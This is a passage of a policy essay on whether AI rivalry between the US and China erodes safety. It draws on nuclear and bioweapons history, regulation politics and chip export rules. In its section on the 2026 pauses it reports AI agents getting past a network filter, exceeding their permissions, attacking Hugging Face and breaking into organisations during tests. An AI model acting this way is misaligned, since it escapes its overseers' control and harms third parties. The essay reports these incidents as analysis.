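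Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a cluster was doing. The same processors can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next. A new data centre takes many months to build, which gives a rival time to notice, but a state could switch an existing one to forbidden work in days. Detecting the switch would require inspectors on site, reliable records from the chips or employees willing to report violations. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining several such methods, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat.

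Inspectors would find it almost impossible to count better training methods or finished models, since a method can fit in an engineer's head and a model on a few portable drives. Nor could they easily tell whether a laboratory had tested its model seriously. An agreement that each side would "be careful" would therefore be very hard to verify. A limit on the size of training runs would be much easier to verify, although it would restrict safe models along with dangerous ones. American and Soviet negotiators made a similar compromise in 1972, when they limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads, because satellites could count only the launchers.

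Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is rare. A state has to show enough to prove that it is complying, but if it shows more, its rival may learn how to attack it. The problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, as they are for most AI. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect because it would be unusually large and nobody would yet depend on it. They recommend keeping its computers separate from the military's.

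The project may be less distinct from ordinary commercial and military AI work than Katzke and Futerman hope. American and Chinese companies train frontier models and serve customers in the same data centres, and these models already have military uses. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run across many small sites or needed far fewer chips. A limit on the number of processors would have to become stricter as algorithms improved, and might eventually stop working.

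Sacks is therefore right about a general promise to slow down or take more care, which neither country could verify. He is probably wrong about a limit on the largest training runs, at least while those runs still need enormous clusters. He also treats verification as a problem only with China, but Beijing can't easily see what OpenAI or Anthropic is training in-house either. Washington could test his claim without giving up much by offering to exchange lists of large data centres with Beijing, then checking China's list against US satellite images.

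## Have states traded safety for speed?

Governments rushing to build weapons have often accepted dangers that they could have reduced by waiting. Most of the people at risk were their own workers and citizens, and few of them knew it. It is harder to find a government that went ahead with a weapon it believed had a substantial chance of destroying its own country, but a race to AGI might force leaders to decide whether to take that risk.

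### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each fusion would release more heat, so the reaction could spread until it burned the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, travelled to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton.

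Compton feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but he feared ending humanity more. He later wrote that accepting slavery under the Nazis would have been better than taking that risk. In the race models, that preference corresponds to an enmity below 1, even with Hitler as the rival.

Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the fire would go out. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later wrote up a fuller calculation. Even under assumptions that favoured ignition, the energy losses were at least 1.6 times the gains. The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable". Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the United States tested one bomb and dropped two.

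The Manhattan Project deserves credit for checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But the check took only calculations by a few physicists, and it didn't delay the bomb. Nobody had to choose between a risky bomb in 1945 and a safe one in 1946, so the case doesn't show what Compton would have done if caution had required a delay.

Scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, later badly miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. AGI developers are in a worse position than Bethe was, because they have no well-tested theory for calculating whether a model will escape.

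The Manhattan Project also continued after Allied investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that its rival, Germany, was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

### A secret programme and a missing filter

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that did civilian medical work as cover for weapons research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

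Soviet officials knew they were breaking the treaty, and they feared that the Americans were breaking it too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States had destroyed its stocks, but many in Moscow thought this was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later wrote that US intelligence may have encouraged the mistake by feeding the Soviets false reports of a continuing American programme.

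On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started the machinery without replacing it. At least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

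After the leak, Soviet leaders moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan and expanded it. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the danger was mostly local. But the programme also worked on smallpox, which could have spread around the world and back to Moscow. The programme is probably the closest historical match to what people fear from an AI race, because a frightened government broke its promise, had an avoidable accident, lied about it and carried on.

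The United States declined to race for biological weapons. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale for two decades but gained no advantage it could use. Nixon could accept the risk of cheating because American nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack. A country could safely give up AGI only if it had something similar to fall back on.

### Plutonium in a hurry

The clearest examples of officials trading safety for time come from the early nuclear weapons complexes. At Hanford, in Washington State, workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The fuel contained radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer, but the amount halves every eight days. About 7 percent is left after 30 days, and waiting two more months would have cut that to less than 0.05 percent.

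Hanford's managers knew that letting the fuel cool for longer would reduce releases of radioactive iodine, but they also knew that Washington wanted plutonium quickly, at first for use in the war. In 1945 the plant released more than half a million curies of radioactive iodine, compared with about 15 curies from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Releases fell steeply in 1946, when operators let the fuel cool for longer.

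In December 1949, three months after the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test, Hanford released several thousand more curies on purpose. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants by their emissions. People living nearby learned of the release only in 1986.

The Soviet plant at Mayak, in the Urals, was worse. Soviet leaders feared America's monopoly on the bomb and wanted their own as soon as possible. In January 1949 corrosion forced operators to shut down Mayak's only reactor. To avoid a delay of about a year, workers removed some 39,000 blocks of uranium so that the plant could reuse them, and many received dangerous doses of radiation. The Soviet Union tested its bomb that August.

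Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, from which villagers drank. In 1957 the cooling on a waste tank failed and the tank exploded. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people and did not publicly acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

Both governments also took risks so they could fire quickly. In January 1961 an American bomber on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single switch had prevented one from exploding. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air because it feared a Soviet surprise attack, and it kept flying them for seven more years, until further crashes had scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland.

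Soviet officials did more harm than American ones, but both hid what they were doing from the people it endangered. Democracy did little to protect Hanford's neighbours while the plant's records were secret, and it would offer just as little protection if an AI race moved frontier research into classified projects.

### The state that did not match its rivals

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. Its leaders knew both superpowers were far ahead and had good reason to fear them. American officials had discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before the test, and Soviet officials hinted at a strike in 1969. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet one at about 40,000. China had perhaps 250 in the early 2010s, and for decades only about 20 of its missiles could reach the mainland United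 States.

The political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros attribute China's small nuclear arsenal mainly to Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping's belief that a few weapons able to survive an attack were enough to deter one. Politics also kept the army's strategists from developing more ambitious plans. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is little evidence of restraint, because China could break it in minutes. The small arsenal is much better evidence, because China could have built more weapons.

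China was less restrained in how it tested nuclear weapons than in how many it built. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead nearly 900 kilometres across its own territory. The Soviet Union had done much the same ten years earlier. A state can stay out of a race to build more weapons and still take a serious risk to prove that its weapons work.

China's restraint has since weakened. In 2021 American researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030, compared with an American stockpile of roughly 3,700. The most likely reason is that Beijing no longer trusts a small force to survive accurate American missiles and get past American missile defences, although Xi may also want an arsenal that fits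 a great power.

China chose not to match its rivals' nuclear arsenals for about half a century, so rivalry does not always force a state to copy what others do. But China could accept being far behind because a few bombs that survived an attack could still destroy Moscow or, later, Los Angeles. Leaders who think AGI would make even those bombs useless will not find this precedent very reassuring.

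### China as a reason for fewer rules

American officials have used China as an argument against AI regulation for several years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, the White House said the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership. Companies make the same argument. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

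When asked about safety controls on American models in July 2026, Trump said his administration had to be careful not to restrict companies and then find that "all of a sudden, we come in second to China" (Los Angeles Times, *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'*, 2026).

Trump made his "deep second position" remark in the CBS interview broadcast on 8 November. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that the interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded him that some industry leaders see a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway, and that the risk was manageable and less real than people claimed. Financial Express quotes him as saying that without the technology the United States would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage".

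Trump rejected the estimate of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, so the interview does not show him knowingly accepting that risk to beat China. He is better described as the optimistic state in the game of haste and care, whose low estimate of the danger is enough to start a race. Evidence that the danger was real might therefore change his policy even if he remained as determined to stay ahead.

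He also told Douthat that he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. But Lautier notes that in December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so he accepted only safety rules that did not exist yet.

Trump signed a similar accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the Associated Press described the arrangement as a promise to "self-police", and no law enforces it. Rivalry with China evidently did not stop Trump from supporting safeguards, but he chose ones that a company could drop if it began to fall behind.

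Nobody has said how large a lead would make binding rules acceptable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead before slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, none of them had a clear answer. Amodei's essay on pacing doesn't specify a size either, since he wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

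Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, but Americans keep finding other reasons to think China is winning, such as its ambitions or its resources. In the race models, a bigger lead makes the leader safer because the leader gives up some of it to work on safety, but a leader that never feels far enough ahead will keep putting that off.

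### Does rivalry erode rules?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if a temporary gain in speed creates a lasting lead, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and winning adds more security than the missing safeguards take away.

His evidence for the first point is that leads disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures exaggerate how far China caught up, because scores on an easy test bunch near the top and ordinary users rarely ask the hardest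 questions. But even a lead of six or seven months is short compared with how long a law stays in force.

It is hard to settle whether regulation slows AI companies down. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed them up by reducing uncertainty, but China's approval process delayed chatbots by three to six months in 2023. That delay affected commercial products more than research, and Chinese companies later narrowed the gap with US companies, so a rule can delay products by months without causing a country to fall further behind.

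US legislation gives mixed support to his main claim, that rivalry erodes rules. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but it has also refused to stop the states from passing their own, despite lobbyists' warnings that state laws would let China win the race. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

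In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly to help European companies compete. At the same time, it added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

China has also added rules during the rivalry. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the Future of Life Institute, in its December 2025 index, credited China's binding requirements on content labelling and incident reporting with giving Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western companies in some areas. The China argument therefore seems most effective against binding national rules for frontier developers, and much less effective against state laws and against rules on harms that voters or the Communist Party already worry about.

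### Has rivalry made China less careful?

The Interim Measures of July 2023 are the best candidate for a Chinese rule that rivalry weakened. Regulators had published a stricter draft that April. Abiri writes that the final version dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for truthful output, but kept the security assessments and the controls on content. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar he cites, argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

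The final version also narrowed the rules' scope. The April draft covered research and development of generative AI products as well as public services, while the final text exempts models that a laboratory uses only in-house. This may have been the most important change for the risk of losing control of AI.

But the motive is uncertain. Abiri concedes that evidence about Beijing's intentions is circumstantial, because outsiders see only speeches and successive drafts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the change in a "Catch-Up Era", from 2022 to early 2025, when Beijing loosened restrictions to boost economic growth. Chinese leaders had seen from ChatGPT how far behind they were, so they wanted growth partly to compete with America. Companies may also have persuaded regulators that nobody could build a chatbot that was always truthful.

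China also has no comprehensive AI law, although the Carnegie Endowment thought in 2023 that one was likely in the coming years. Rivalry may have contributed to the delay, and the CAC's preference for writing rules one technology at a time may have too.

It is even harder to show that rivalry between states hurried a particular release. DeepSeek launched its V3.2 model in December 2025 without publishing any safety tests, and Transformer's Shakeel Hashim called this "extremely irresponsible" if the company had skipped them. He also worried that the release would strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners on safety. But there is no sign that officials asked DeepSeek to hurry.

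In September 2026, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, ten leading Chinese companies released 16 models. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* takes this as a sign that they had little appetite for slowing down. A DeepSeek engineer's reason was that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, which is unrelated to national power. American companies were not much slower. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least 10 to 12 new or updated models from five of them in the same month.

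No public record shows Chinese officials ordering a company to release a model early or skip a safety test to beat the United States. In at least one case, rivalry seems to have slowed a release. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical failures then delayed the model. The lack of a documented order is only weak evidence that none was given, because such an order would probably be secret and Chinese journalists could not easily report it.

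### Chips as pressure

The United States also competes by slowing China down, which does not require American companies to be less careful. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with more than a certain amount of computing power from controlled chips. The rule can apply to chips already installed. It also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials think the risk of smuggling is high.

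The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the 100,000 processors that Huawei considers the minimum for training the best models. A Chinese laboratory could still rent enough chips abroad to run many safety tests, but far too few to train a frontier model.

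The rule could reduce China's AI computing power. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of the country's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to "consultation and cooperation". Two days later Xi met Trump, and China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips.

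Beijing may have kept quiet because it did not see the rule as Trump's own policy. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributed the rule to "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" in Washington. Trump gave that view some support. Asked about divisions in his administration over China, he said nobody would want to insult the country just before visiting it. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he also suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

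If American pressure makes China reckless, one would expect Beijing to weaken its AI rules or tell laboratories to hurry. It has not visibly done either, but it has had only a few weeks to respond. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which gives their customers a reason to finish large training runs before the middle of February 2027. A laboratory that expects to lose access to its chips then might well postpone safety experiments until after the deadline. If several Chinese companies release major models that winter with fewer tests than before, the licensing rule will be a likely cause.

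### The pauses of 2026

Leading AI companies have paused some of their work despite competition, which suggests that competition leaves some room for caution. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September one of OpenAI's agents got past a network filter during training, and the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions.

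Shelving that model was probably the largest competitive sacrifice among these decisions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 above OpenAI's best released model at the time, so OpenAI was letting a competitor stay ahead for longer. The August pause was a smaller sacrifice. It lasted two weeks, about a thirteenth of a six-month lead over China, and OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards.

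The pauses show that a company can slow down alone. They are weaker evidence that one would slow down before an accident, since they came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. By then caution was also good business, because companies do not want to buy an agent that might attack somebody, and American regulators and senators were investigating. The pauses suggest that the risk of lawsuits and lost customers can make a company careful even in a race. A government racing for national power has no customers to lose and can often block lawsuits by keeping its work secret, as happened to people living near Hanford and Mayak.

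### Whose rivalry is it?

In February, six months before these events, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition resembles Amodei's later argument about China, but Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so OpenAI and Google could keep it from pausing even if every Chinese laboratory closed.

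Commercial rivalry speeds up companies in both countries. Transformer reported that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025. No American interest was at stake in whether customers chose OpenAI or Google. According to the Los Angeles Times, DeepSeek started a price war in which a company might as well not compete unless its new model is cheaper or more capable than DeepSeek's. Chinese companies face that pressure from each other as much as from American companies.

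Without foreign rivals, OpenAI would still have raced Google, and DeepSeek would still have raced Alibaba. But Cruz and Trump would have lost their main argument against regulation, and Washington would have had no reason to write the chip rule. On this evidence, competition between companies explains most of the hurry to release models, while competition between states mainly affects which rules governments are willing to impose.

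Commercial and national rivalry make each other worse. A government could end much of the commercial race by requiring every company in the country to pass the same safety tests, so that none would lose ground to a domestic competitor by being careful. Anthropic's condition for pausing would then be much easier to meet. The White House refuses to impose such a rule if it might let China catch up, so each American company may slow down if it chooses but fears that the others won't.
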